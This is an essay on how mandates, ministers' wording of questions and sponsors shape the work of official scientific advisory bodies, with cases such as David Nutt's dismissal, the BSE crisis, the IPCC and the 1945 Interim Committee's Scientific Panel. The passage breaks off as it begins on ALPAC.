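# How mandates, ministers' questions and elections limit official scientific advisory bodies

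## What official scientific advisory bodies are and who gives them their tasks

An official scientific advisory body is a group of outside experts that a government, or several governments jointly, appoints to give scientific advice. The experts weigh evidence and may recommend a course of action, but they have no power to decide. British bodies advise on subjects ranging from food and the environment to road safety and building design, according to the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021). The United States had 1,021 federal advisory committees, scientific and otherwise, in fiscal year 2023, including 264 in the Department of Health and Human Services, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a briefing for Congress (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024).

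An advisory body's sponsor is the minister, department or assembly that appoints it and receives its advice. The sponsor usually writes the body's mandate, which states what the body may consider and produce. British officials call this document "terms of reference" and American officials call it a "charter". A request is a specific question that the sponsor asks the body within the mandate. Some bodies may also give own-initiative advice, on questions they choose themselves. A sponsor can therefore shape advice without interfering in the science, by choosing the subject, the wording of the question, the members and the timetable.

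### How advisory bodies differ from their neighbours

Advisory bodies make recommendations and, unlike regulators, cannot permit or forbid anything. In Britain, the Home Office runs a regulator that handles applications for licences to experiment on animals, and a separate unit that develops the policy the regulator carries out. The Animals in Science Committee, a group of outside experts, is independent of both. Under its *Ways of Working Document* (2026), members scrutinise licence applications that the regulator refers to them and advise ministers on the wider rules. At the Food Standards Agency, committees assess risks but do not decide how to manage them. Under the agency's *Good practice guidelines for Science Advisory Committees*, a committee's chair may join the board's discussion of a paper based on the committee's findings, to confirm how the paper reflects the advice and to answer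 questions on the science.

A chief scientific adviser also does not make the final decision, but is employed by the government. British departmental advisers meet weekly with the government's chief scientific adviser to discuss departments' scientific priorities, according to the Government Office for Science's *Guidance for government chief scientific advisers and their officials*. The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) allows outside advisers to publish their research and speak openly about their advice, even when it appears to conflict with policy. These rules do not cover employed advisers, who are bound by other professional codes.

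National academies, self-governing societies of scientists, can advise a government and still choose the experts. American law protects this arrangement. Under the United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the current text of the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a committee that the National Academy of Sciences creates does not count as a federal advisory committee. An agency may use its advice only if no agency or federal officer actually managed or controlled the committee. But the agency signs the agreement under which the academy works, so it has some say over the subject.

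A self-appointed expert group has no sponsor or mandate. Its members can choose what to study and when to publish, but ministers do not have to reply to them and departments do not have to give them access to files. The group does not become an official body just because civil servants read its reports. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that an outside group that officials merely consult comes under the American act only if the government exercises "actual management or control" over it.

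Official bodies also differ in how long they last. Britain's two main standing forms are councils, which look across a department's whole use of science, and committees, which keep to one topic. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *GO-Science Review of Science Advisory Councils 2013* (2014) that such bodies were "easier to start than to stop", although the Home Office had recently wound up its poisons board. Standing bodies often hand work to temporary groups. At the environment department, every sub-group of the science council except the one on exotic diseases had a time limit and a defined task. Commissions of inquiry are also temporary. A government appoints one to investigate a single matter and report, and in Sweden this is the usual way of preparing a law. SAGE, which advises British ministers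 in emergencies, is harder to classify because it has no fixed membership and is not formally an advisory committee.

### The rules in Britain and the United States

Under the British Principles, advisers respect the government's democratic mandate to make decisions based on a wide range of factors, of which science is only one. In return, ministers keep politics out of the advisers' work. They also agree not to prejudge advice or reject it before publication, and to explain publicly any decision that departs from it.

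Under the UK government's Code of Practice, a committee's job includes pointing out possible future concerns within its terms of reference. It should also help set its own agenda and watch for new threats and opportunities in its area of responsibility. For most committees, the sponsor sets the terms of reference and so limits which subjects they can choose to raise with ministers.

A committee's remit can change. Members should have a chance to discuss the terms at least every three years, the committee can take its objections to the sponsor, and some terms are broad enough to leave room for interpretation. A concern that falls between two committees can also be raised through a council, since councils advise departments on which committees they need. This only works if the department has a council, and in 2014 MPs pointed out to Walport that the Department of Health had none and the culture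 department had just wound up its own.

The Code is guidance rather than law. Departments and committees should follow it where possible, and enforcement has been light. When the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked Walport whether advisory bodies complied with an earlier edition, he said that they did as far as he knew, but that he had not written to each one to ask. So the British documents are better evidence of how officials intend the system to work than of how it works in practice.

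The United States regulates its advisory committees by a statute that Congress passed in 1972 because, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, the committees had multiplied and operated neither consistently nor openly. Under the act, a committee cannot meet until it has filed a charter stating its objectives, its scope, the official to whom it reports and the time it needs. A federal officer must call or approve every meeting and, unless the committee advises the president, approve the agenda. The officer also chairs or attends each meeting and may adjourn it if the officer judges that the public interest requires it. By contrast, the chair of Britain's Animals in Science Committee sets its agenda, in consultation with officials. American committees work more openly than most British ones, with meetings that are public unless the president or an agency head closes them for a reason the law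 allows.

An American committee also expires after two years unless its creator renews it or Congress has provided otherwise, so a sponsor can end a line of advice by doing nothing. A president cannot use an executive order to abolish a committee required by statute, and such committees made up 58 per cent of the 2023 count. But even a committee that Congress made permanent must file a new charter every two years, and the General Services Administration, which oversees the system, treats it as inactive without an approved charter.

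Committees that agencies create at their own discretion are easier to remove. Presidents ordered agencies to end at least a third of them in 1993 and again in 2019. NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026) cites an analysis by the journal *Nature* which found that the second Trump administration has terminated more than 100 science-focused committees. The White House called the dissolved committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". One of them, on long COVID, had recruited doctors, researchers and a patient with years of experience of the disease but never held a meeting.

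### The path of a request

The British government has twice asked the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs whether it should control khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant. Les Iversen, who chaired the council, described the case to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2014. A Home Secretary first asked in 2008 or 2009. The council judged the drug not harmful enough to control, and the government took the advice. The Home Office asked again some years later.

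Anyone can raise a concern, including a doctor, a local MP, an official or a member of the advisory body. It becomes a request only when the department that sponsors the body takes it up, so that department can limit advice from the start by not asking for it. Some bodies can act without a request, as the drugs council did when it began a review of cocaine. Other departments may need the sponsor's consent to make a request. Since 2026, Britain's science department has been able to put requests directly to the Animals in Science Committee, but only with the Home Office's agreement.

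Officials then write most of the wording. Each year ministers send the Animals in Science Committee a list of priorities and the outputs they want. The Home Office's policy unit co-ordinates this list and follows it with detailed requests that set out the context and the specific advice it needs. The Food Standards Agency defines the issue in discussion with the relevant committee's secretariat, and the committee's chair can send the task back for further discussion. Wording a question lets officials frame it by choosing what it takes for granted, which options it compares and what counts as a good outcome. The khat request was about legal control, so that became the matter for the council to settle.

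The sponsor usually chooses the members. For the animals committee, the chair sits on the panel that recruits ordinary members and the Home Office's chief scientific adviser advises on the balance of expertise, but the Home Secretary makes the final decision. A minister can also end an appointment for any reason with three months' notice. In the United States, agency heads choose members unless a statute or the president has provided otherwise. The limits of that power are in dispute. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that a federal appeals court has considered a lower court's order that suspended the health secretary's appointments to a vaccine committee.

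Limited time also restricts the work. Members of the Animals in Science Committee receive no fee and work an estimated fifteen to twenty days a year. The committee proposes its own timetable for the minister's requests and may take up other subjects "within available resources". A long list of ministerial priorities can leave members no time for subjects of their own, even if no one forbids them.

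Once the work begins, the members, and above all the chair, hold most of the power. On khat, the drugs council's working group reviewed the science, visited cities with Somali and Ethiopian communities and gathered the views of residents, MPs and councillors. The animals committee opens and closes its full meetings with sessions for members and the secretariat only, and officials from the policy unit may sit in on the rest. Under the UK government's Code, members should challenge the assumptions behind the advice, and their reports should record serious disagreement. Members still depend on the department for its unpublished information. If officials withhold any, the secretariat should tell the chair and explain why, but the Code gives the committee no power to compel its release.

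The secretariats that help British committees draft their advice commonly come from the sponsoring department. They must act impartially, but their tasks under the Code include helping committees frame advice so that it "lands appropriately with decision makers". This may be no more than good editing, but it puts the department's employees close to decisions about what to emphasise.

Publication rules determine how long a minister can keep advice private. The animals committee publishes its advice five working days after the minister receives it, unless someone objects or there is another pressing reason to wait. The drugs council once gave ministers two weeks, and Iversen told MPs that ministers sometimes used the time to reach a decision almost on the day of publication, as if they had not properly considered the report. Under a later protocol, ministers received reports only on the day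 of publication. During an election period, the Code allows British bodies to keep working but not to publish.

The minister then may accept the advice, reject it or take time to decide. When the council again recommended against controlling khat, Theresa May, then Home Secretary, disagreed. She met Iversen to explain why and set out her reasons in a letter of three or four pages, which he called a model of its kind. The Animals in Science Committee can expect a similar meeting and letter if a minister means to reject its main recommendations, and ministers aim to reply to all its advice within six months. In the United States, after a presidential committee reports in public, the president or a delegate has a year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. All these duties begin only when a body gives its advice, and neither the British Code nor the Principles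 require a minister to explain a decision not to ask a question.

This division of labour limits official advice in three ways. Advisory bodies mostly answer the questions their sponsors ask, so their mandates and the wording of each request shape the advice before any expert looks at the evidence. People in office may have no reason to ask about long-range issues, whose main harms, or the main benefits of preventing them, come well after the next election. Elections also change politicians' incentives at regular intervals. This pattern, known as the electoral cycle, can affect which problems governments choose to study and whether they act on what they learn.

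## What a mandate allows a body to consider and say

A mandate usually sets a body's subject, what is excluded from it, the kind of output the body may produce, who may start a piece of work, and how long the body lasts. A sponsor can set each of these separately, and a restriction in one can keep a matter out of the advice even if the others would allow it.

A mandate often limits an advisory body to the subjects covered by one law or department. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts illegal drugs into classes A, B and C, and the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises on which class a drug belongs in. David Nutt, a psychiatrist who chaired the council at the time, explained in a lecture that alcohol and tobacco fall under other laws, which treat them as foods or commodities (Nutt (2009), in *Estimating drug harms*). A minister therefore cannot use a ranking of drugs within the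 Act to compare cannabis with whisky. The council has sometimes considered substances outside the Act. For example, its 2006 report on young people's drug use also covered drinking and smoking.

A mandate may let a body assess a danger but not the possible responses to it. A Food Standards Agency committee, which only assesses risks, could find a chemical in food harmful but would not compare a ban with a warning label. A mandate may limit a body to describing evidence, or let it set out options or recommend one of them. Under the British Code of Practice, ministers may ask a committee to comment on options that the government has drawn up. If the committee may only comment on those options, one that officials did not think of may never be discussed.

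The drugs council reviewed cocaine on its own initiative. Les Iversen, who succeeded Nutt as chair, told the Science and Technology Committee in 2014 that cocaine use had tripled in a decade and that members worried middle-class diners thought it was a safe party drug. If the council had only been able to answer requests, it would have had to wait for a minister to ask before giving its warning.

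How long a body lasts determines whether anyone checks what became of its advice. A temporary sub-group of the environment department's science council examined the government's first assessment of the risks of climate change and recommended how to do the next one. The council later called officials back to report what they had done, or to justify doing nothing. A temporary group with no permanent council behind it could not have done that. A detailed mandate can also restrict a body, and Swedish governments have given commissions of inquiry increasingly long directives.

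### How Defra redrew its council's mandate

The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) set up its Science Advisory Council in 2004 to support and challenge its chief scientific adviser. Ten years later, Defra officials with no direct involvement in the council's work reviewed it. They concluded that an evidence-based department needed such a body, but that its remit should be "more tightly and clearly defined" (Defra, 2015). They suggested clear limits on the council's role, which might let it advise on developing policy when asked but not comment on policy decisions.

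Some of the reasons were practical. The council had a chair and six members, met four times a year and had an annual budget of about £35,000. Several people in the department and on the council thought its remit was too broad for the time available. Most of those who commented also found it more useful on strategy and urgent matters than on detailed questions of evidence. Policy officials found the tone of meetings too challenging at times, and some thought its advice came too late or was too critical of early-stage work. Thirteen of the 29 responses came from Defra's own policy and evidence staff and six from council members. People whose work the council examined therefore had a large say in changing its role, although council members supported the changes too.

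The Science Advisory Council's currently published *Terms of reference* closely follow the review's main headings. The table compares these terms with those in force during the review.

| Part of the mandate | Terms at the time of the review | Terms now published |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Evidence behind Defra's policies, including gaps likely in the foreseeable future, and strategic issues of concern across government | Defra's strategy for obtaining evidence, its methods of gathering it and its use of it in policy |
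| Exclusions | No bar on commenting on policy decisions | No such bar |
| Output | Published advice, sub-group reports and an annual report | Advice, assurance, "constructive challenge" and targeted support |
| Who may start work | Ministers and officials by request, or the council on its own initiative | The chair and the chief scientific adviser agree the main tasks each April and keep them under review |
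| Lifetime | Standing council with temporary sub-groups | Standing council with sub-groups |

The proposed bar on commenting on decisions would have been hard to reconcile with the Code of Practice, which, as the reviewers noted, lets both sides state their positions openly if they cannot resolve a disagreement. The removal of clauses that let the council advise on its own initiative and listed horizon scanning (looking ahead for emerging problems) may matter more. The reviewers wanted the council to keep contributing to horizon scanning, but the published terms do not mention it.

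The council can still do the work without the clause. It still operates under the Code, under which committees are expected to watch for new threats, and its chair can propose a distant problem as one of the year's tasks. But the chair now has to agree those tasks with the department's chief scientific adviser, who may want members to spend their time on more pressing work.

The council's earlier work shows what could be lost as a result. Chris Gilligan, then its chair, told MPs in 2014 that the council had reviewed tree health before ash dieback, a fungal disease, became an emergency in Britain. It advised the department to base its approach on how diseases spread and where the risks lay. Within months the country had to adopt that approach in a hurry. At that time the council regularly put horizon scanning on its agenda. It also held short sessions without officials so that members could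 set their own agenda as well as respond to the department's.

### The climate panel's rule against prescribing policy

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) covers a much wider subject than Defra's council but has a stricter rule about what it may say. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and 195 governments are members. Its authors, mostly unpaid scientists, assess published research on how the climate is changing, what the effects are and how people could respond. The panel describes its reports as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and the United Nations has applied the same formula to its scientific panel on AI.

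Under this rule, authors can describe what a choice would require or lead to, but they cannot recommend it. They may write that holding warming to 1.5°C would require the world's net carbon dioxide emissions to fall to zero around the middle of the century, and they may compare the costs and side effects of different ways of doing so. They may not write that governments ought to aim for 1.5°C, or that a particular country ought to close its coal plants.

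The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) can assess a climate goal, but someone else has to set it. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, governments agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C and invited the IPCC to report on that limit in 2018. Researchers had until then published far less on 1.5°C than on 2°C, the more familiar target, and the invitation gave them a reason to study the lower limit more.

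Member governments control the beginning and end of each report. They nominate experts for the meeting that drafts the outline, then amend and approve the outline. Scientists write the chapters, and outside experts and governments review the drafts. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors and approve it by consensus. The authors can reject wording that conflicts with the chapters, which governments accept as a whole rather than line by line. This gives governments considerable influence over what the summary emphasises or leaves out, but much less over the science in the full report.

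At a meeting in Berlin to approve the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, for example, governments removed figures that showed emissions by country income group. The information remained in the full report. Delegates from some middle-income countries feared that others would use the groupings in climate negotiations to demand more from them. Even an accurate grouping can suggest which countries should pay, so the objection was not simply an attempt to hide facts. But people who read only the summary missed a comparison that was directly relevant to a central dispute in the negotiations.

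Supporters of the rule argue that science cannot settle how much economic growth a poor country should give up, or how much today's taxpayers owe to people not yet born, and that those decisions belong to governments that answer to their citizens. The rule also helps in diplomacy, because governments with opposed interests, including major oil exporters, approve the same summary, which makes it harder for them to dispute the science in later negotiations.

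Critics reply that authors cannot describe options without making choices of their own. Many of the routes to 1.5°C that the panel has assessed depend on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. Including these routes can make such removal look more dependable than it is, even though the panel does not recommend it. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the panel's group on cutting emissions, and Jan Minx argued in *Science* in 2014 that authors should work like mapmakers, charting several routes, stating the value judgements behind each, and leaving governments to choose among them. This would make the authors' choices easier to see, but they would still have to decide which routes to include.

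### The dismissal of David Nutt

Parliament gave the drugs council a wide mandate in the 1971 Act. The council must review drugs that people misuse or seem likely to misuse, and keep doing so. It may advise ministers, whether or not they have asked, on ways to prevent or deal with the harm, including ways that would require a change in the law. Ministers must consult the council before moving a drug into a different class.

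In 2007 the Home Secretary asked the council to review cannabis, citing public concern about the effects of stronger forms on mental health. A drug's class sets the maximum penalties, which for possession were then two years in prison for class C and five for class B. The council found a probable but weak causal link between cannabis and psychotic illness, and in 2008 it recommended leaving the drug in class C. Jacqui Smith, then Home Secretary, accepted all 21 recommendations except those on classification and moved cannabis to class B. Her reasons were public perception, the needs of the police and caution about young people's health.

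Until then, each side had kept to its role. The conflict grew when Nutt continued the argument in public. In February 2009 Smith made him apologise for comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding, according to Times Higher Education's *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*. In a July lecture at King's College London, he called the risk of psychosis from cannabis "relatively small". The council's analysis found that cannabis smokers were about 2.6 times as likely as others to have a psychotic-like experience, while Nutt put tobacco smokers' risk of lung cancer at 20 times that of non-smokers. He also criticised the government for treating alcohol and tobacco separately from illegal drugs. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which hosted the lecture, published a version in October. Alan Johnson, who had replaced Smith, dismissed Nutt on 30 October.

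Johnson argued that Nutt had confused two roles. He wrote in his letter of dismissal that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy" (quoted in Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). He told the House of Commons that Nutt's role was "to advise rather than criticise Government policy", according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*. He also wrote to *The Guardian* that he had sacked Nutt not for his views, but because "he cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". The opposition's home affairs spokesman said the decision was right.

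Nutt replied that he had stayed within his remit, which he described as helping the government and Parliament do the right thing for public health. He told Times Higher Education that if he and the council thought the government was unclear about how toxic certain drugs were, it was his job to tell them. He had discussed the lecture with the Home Office beforehand. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies said that the department had cleared the lecture and that Nutt had spoken as a professor.

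Lynne Jones, an MP in Johnson's own party, examined Johnson's case in a letter she published online (Jones (2009), in *Scientific Advice and Government*). By her account, Johnson had also told the Commons that Nutt did not make clear he was speaking personally, and that Nutt published documents without showing them to the Home Office first. Jones rejected the first complaint, citing the host's assurance that Nutt never referred to his role as chair. The second may be compatible with Nutt's account, because discussing a lecture is not the same as submitting the published text. Jones also argued that criticising a policy is different from campaigning against it.

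The Act gave Johnson only limited help with that distinction, because it covers the advice the council gives to ministers and does not explain what its chair may say in a university lecture. Johnson was reasonably concerned that the public might mistake one man's opinion for the council's advice or the government's policy, but he could have addressed this by requiring Nutt to say clearly that he spoke for himself. A ban on criticism goes much further, because an expert who repeats advice that ministers have rejected often sounds critical of their decision. Colin Blakemore, a former head of the Medical Research Council, argued similarly in The Independent's *Sacked* that ministers could not expect experts to keep quiet when the government rejected their advice even before publication.

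Several members of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs resigned, and the council called the events "destabilising" in its annual report. On 10 November the council met Johnson and they agreed how to work together. He promised to write to the whole council with his reasons if he rejected its advice again. Leading scientists, including the president of the Royal Society, pressed for general rules, and the UK government adopted its Principles of scientific advice in response. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009), MPs also asked the government to put the finished principles in the Ministerial Code, which sets standards of conduct for ministers.

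These changes did not alter the council's legal mandate, although its members may have come to read it more narrowly. The Act allows the council to recommend measures unasked, but Iversen told MPs in 2014 that it did not normally talk about policy, though it would if asked. Disputes continued under the new rules. Alex Stevens, a professor of criminal justice, resigned from the council over concerns about ministerial interference in its work, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Professor David Nutt* (2019), a notice of an event marking ten years since Nutt's dismissal.

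### BSE and the decisions ministers left to scientists

Johnson wanted his adviser to stay out of policy, but during the BSE crisis ministers had drawn scientists into it. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) is a fatal brain disease that British vets first identified in cattle in 1986. In 1996 scientists linked it to a new, fatal human illness, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. The government then appointed Lord Phillips, a senior judge, to lead an inquiry into how it had handled BSE up to that point, and he reported in 2000.

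In 1988 ministers asked the Southwood Working Party, a group of four led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, to advise on what BSE meant for animal and human health. None of the four specialised in the family of diseases that includes BSE. Officials had already proposed that the government slaughter sick cattle and compensate the farmers, but the agriculture minister had not agreed. After its first meeting, the working party recommended destroying the carcasses of sick animals, and the government then introduced compulsory slaughter. Ministers had thus waited for a few scientists to meet before making a decision that involved public money and farming as well as disease.

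In its February 1989 report, the working party judged that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. This was a provisional opinion based on very little evidence. The working party's mandate was to advise on a new disease, and it disbanded after reporting, so it could not formally revise its conclusion as the evidence changed. Later committees took up the subject, but the Phillips Inquiry found that officials and ministers went on citing the report for years as though it had shown scientifically that the risk was remote.

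The working party's informal status may have added to the problem. Lord Phillips spoke about the inquiry's lessons at a meeting in 2001, and a summary by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2001) lists care in using expert committees among them. Participants at the meeting recalled that the government had set the group up informally, and they welcomed the formal codes for advisory committees that followed the crisis.

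Ministers relied on scientists even more openly in March 1996. The Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), the government's main expert committee on BSE, had concluded that exposure to the disease was the most likely explanation for ten unusual human cases. Ministers asked the committee what to do about beef. It recommended that licensed plants remove the bones from the meat of cattle over thirty months old, and the government announced that it would follow this advice. Within weeks, the government dropped the plan and kept nearly all such cattle out of the food supply instead. Shops and farmers had doubted that deboned beef would restore customers' confidence, and specialists in brain disease had no particular authority on that question.

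*The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, a commentary on the inquiry's findings, says the government wrongly pushed its expert committees into the "policy-making limelight" and manipulated SEAC in particular. A Commons debate also included the criticism that ministers and officials had relied too heavily on scientific committees for policy advice, while dissenting scientists had met with derision (Hansard, 2001). A minister who cites a committee's answer can avoid defending the decision as his own, and the committee then has a stake in defending an answer that new evidence may undermine.

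Lord Phillips concluded that a government should not normally ask a scientific committee which policy to adopt if the choice depends on matters outside the members' expertise. The committee can still set out the options and explain the likely effects of each. The department then has to weigh the options against cost, public confidence and whatever else matters. It also needs its own scientists who can understand and question the committee's work.

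Some politicians drew a stricter lesson. Two months after the report came out, the MP Joan Ruddock asked the environment minister, Michael Meacher, whether the committee on releases of genetically modified organisms would keep to assessing risks and stop giving policy advice, and whether administrators would replace the scientists in its secretariat. In Hansard (2000), Meacher replied that nearly a quarter of the issues in the report concerned scientific advisory committees. He corrected the point about the secretariat, because the inquiry had stressed the value of scientists inside departments, and left the other points for the government's full response.

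### What follows for narrow and wide mandates

A narrow mandate suits a question that comes up repeatedly and has a clear boundary. For example, expert panels advise Britain's transport department on heart disease and eyesight in drivers, and would gain little from being allowed to discuss transport policy in general. A narrow mandate works badly for a new problem, because officials have to set its limits before anyone knows what will matter. BSE first appeared as a disease of cattle, and a committee confined to animal health would have had no reason to consider what people were eating.

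Phillips's warning is about the kind of output ministers ask for, and heeding it does not require narrowing the body's subject. A sponsor can let a body examine anything in its field, and start work unasked, but expect it to set out options instead of choosing one. The body could then raise a subject that ministers would rather avoid and still leave the decision to them. The climate panel has a wide subject and is also expected not to choose between options, but governments approve the outlines of its reports, so its authors are less free to choose what they examine.

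Members with a wide mandate also need time to use it and some protection when they do. Defra's council could look ahead and act on its own initiative, but it had too little time to do everything in its terms of reference well. An Act of Parliament gave the drugs council the right to offer unrequested advice, and a minister could not change that alone. But the council's chair still held his post only as long as the Home Secretary had confidence in him.

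## How the wording of a question shapes the answer

A body with a wide mandate and well-protected members can still give misleading advice if its sponsor asks the wrong question. Framing a question means choosing what it takes for granted, which options it compares and what counts as a good outcome. Everyone who writes a question makes these choices because no committee can examine everything, and they usually do not intend to mislead.

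Framing is different from bias. Experts are biased when money, loyalty or attachment to a theory affects how they read the evidence, and a sponsor can reduce that risk by appointing people who disagree. Changing the members would not fix a badly framed question, because honest people with the same evidence would tend to answer it the same way. Framing also differs from the limits of a mandate, which determine what a body may consider. The drugs council's mandate, for instance, was far wider than the question ministers asked it about khat.

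### One set of results and three answers

In this invented example, a health department is considering a blood test that can detect a certain cancer before it causes symptoms. Large, well-run trials have compared people who took the test every two years with people who did not. The table shows the results per 100,000 people over ten years.

| | Not tested | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 1,000 | 1,200 |
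| Cancers found at an early stage | 300 | 720 |
| Deaths from the cancer | 400 | 380 |
| Cost of testing | None | £20 million |

If the minister asks a committee whether the test finds tumours earlier, the answer is yes. Doctors caught 60 per cent of cancers at an early stage among people who took the test, and 30 per cent among those who did not.

If the minister asks whether the test reduces deaths, the answer is that it does so only slightly, preventing 20 deaths, or one for every 5,000 people tested. In this example, treatment works almost as well on tumours that doctors find later, so finding them early saves few lives. Most of the 200 extra cancers found in the tested group would never have made anyone ill, so the patients who had them went through treatment they did not need.

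The test cost £1 million for each death it prevented. Suppose that the department could spend the same £20 million on helping people to stop smoking and prevent 100 deaths, at £200,000 each. The answer is then no if the minister asks whether the test is the best use of the money.

A minister who wanted a screening programme could ask the committee only about early detection and then truthfully announce that it had said yes. A finance ministry that opposed the programme could ask only about value for money and get a no. The experts could be honest both times. Even the question about money depends on assumptions, since it counts deaths instead of years of life and compares testing with a single alternative. The test might look like good value compared with an expensive new drug.

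The committee would have to tell the minister, without being asked, that the test finds many more early tumours but saves few lives, because more careful work on the question about early detection would not solve the problem.

### The Scientific Panel and the Franck Report

Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee in May 1945 to advise on wartime control of atomic energy and on postwar research, controls and laws. Nearly all its members were civilians. Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, physicists on the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, formed its Scientific Panel. Their mandate was unusually wide for an advisory body. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), the four had "complete freedom to present their views on any phase of the subject".

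The panel attended the committee's meeting on 31 May. The next day, before the panel had given its written advice, the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The target would be a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

The panel's answer, dated 16 June, begins by summarising the request as one for comments on "the initial use of the new weapon". If that summary is accurate, the request assumed that the weapon would be used and left the scientists to discuss how. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) aimed to improve international relations and to save American lives in the war. They advised the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and to invite suggestions for co-operation.

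They also reported that some of their fellow scientists wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others wanted the military use most likely to make Japan surrender. The four were closer to the second group, because they could propose no demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war". They ended by saying that they had thought about atomic energy for longer than most citizens, but had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" it raised.

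Scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which worked on the bomb's nuclear fuel, started from a different question. On 2 June, Compton, who directed the laboratory, briefed its staff about the Interim Committee. A group led by the Nobel laureate James Franck then formed its own committee. Accounts differ on how much the group knew. According to the same museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), Compton told the staff that the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb, but Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, concludes that he seems not to have.

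Franck's group of seven asked what would happen after the war. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, predicted that without an international agreement a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. Secrecy could not prevent it for more than a few years, because scientists in other countries already knew the basic physics. The United States could not rely on controlling the world's uranium either, since a country as large as Russia was likely to have its own. Other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten.

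They argued that a bigger stockpile would not make the country safe either, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. The only other effective protection they could think of was to scatter America's cities and essential industries.

They applied this forecast to the war with Japan. A surprise attack could destroy the trust an agreement would need, so they preferred to show the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement looked unlikely, they thought even a demonstration might be unwise, because keeping the weapon hidden would delay the arms race and lengthen the American lead. They urged the government to treat the bomb's use as a matter of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency".

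Both groups understood the physics, and both said they had no authority on policy. But the panel judged a demonstration by whether it would end the war, while the Chicago group judged it by whether it would help governments control the weapon afterwards. An explosion on a barren island could therefore meet the Chicago group's standard without meeting the panel's.

The forecast of an arms race was correct. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) credits some of the bomb's creators with clearly foreseeing the problem of nuclear weapons spreading to more countries. The forecast's accuracy does not show that a demonstration would have prevented the race.

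The wording of the request explains only part of the disagreement, because the panel had the chance to consider the Chicago argument. Compton sent the Franck Report to Stimson on 12 June and promised in a covering note that the panel would consider it and report back within days. Byers reads the note as an attempt to weaken the report's effect. Burr (2005) describes it more favourably in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, saying that Compton raised doubts about the recommendations but urged Stimson to study them.

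The panel mentioned the fear that using the bomb would weaken America's position in later negotiations, but gave more weight to the view that military use would improve the chances of preventing war altogether. Byers also points to Compton's political beliefs and to Oppenheimer's close work with General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project.

A different question might not have changed the decision to use the atomic bomb on Japan. Compton recalled that the bomb's use had seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the beginning. Groves later said that the Interim Committee existed less to give advice than to show the world that the War Department had not decided alone. On 21 June the committee confirmed its recommendation to use the bomb without warning, according to the online history *The Manhattan Project*.

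The Chicago group's own question also left things out. Its members treated an agreement to prevent nuclear war as the most important aim. They acknowledged that using the bomb might save American lives, but did not estimate how many people would die if the war went on longer.

Notes of the Interim Committee (1945) for 19 July record that the committee next asked the panel to study the future research programme, particularly the staff and money it would need. At the same meeting, the committee considered a paper on international control by two members, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, but postponed discussing it until after the Potsdam conference of Allied leaders, when the full committee would be available. People inside the government therefore knew of the long-term danger, but the request to the scientists did not mention it.

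This time the panel went beyond what the committee had asked. On 17 August, after the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, its four members sent Stimson general conclusions that they considered more urgent than the technical details. In *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) expected much more powerful weapons and knew of no effective military defence against them. They could not promise that the United States would stay ahead, or that staying ahead would protect it. They wrote that the nation's safety could be based only on "making future wars impossible".

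Two months earlier, the same men had said they had no special competence in political questions. Their mandate had been wide throughout, and the change was their decision to tell the government that staffing and budgets were not its most important problem.

### ALPAC and machine translation

Committees, as well as their sponsors, can frame questions. In the 1960s an American committee on machine translation narrowed the broad request it received.

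The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid for research on automatic translation for about a decade. In October 1963 the foundation's director asked the National Academy of Sciences, on behalf of all three, to set up an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964, with John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories as chair. Its task was to advise on research and development in "the general field of mechanical translation", and it was not restricted to a particular language or use.

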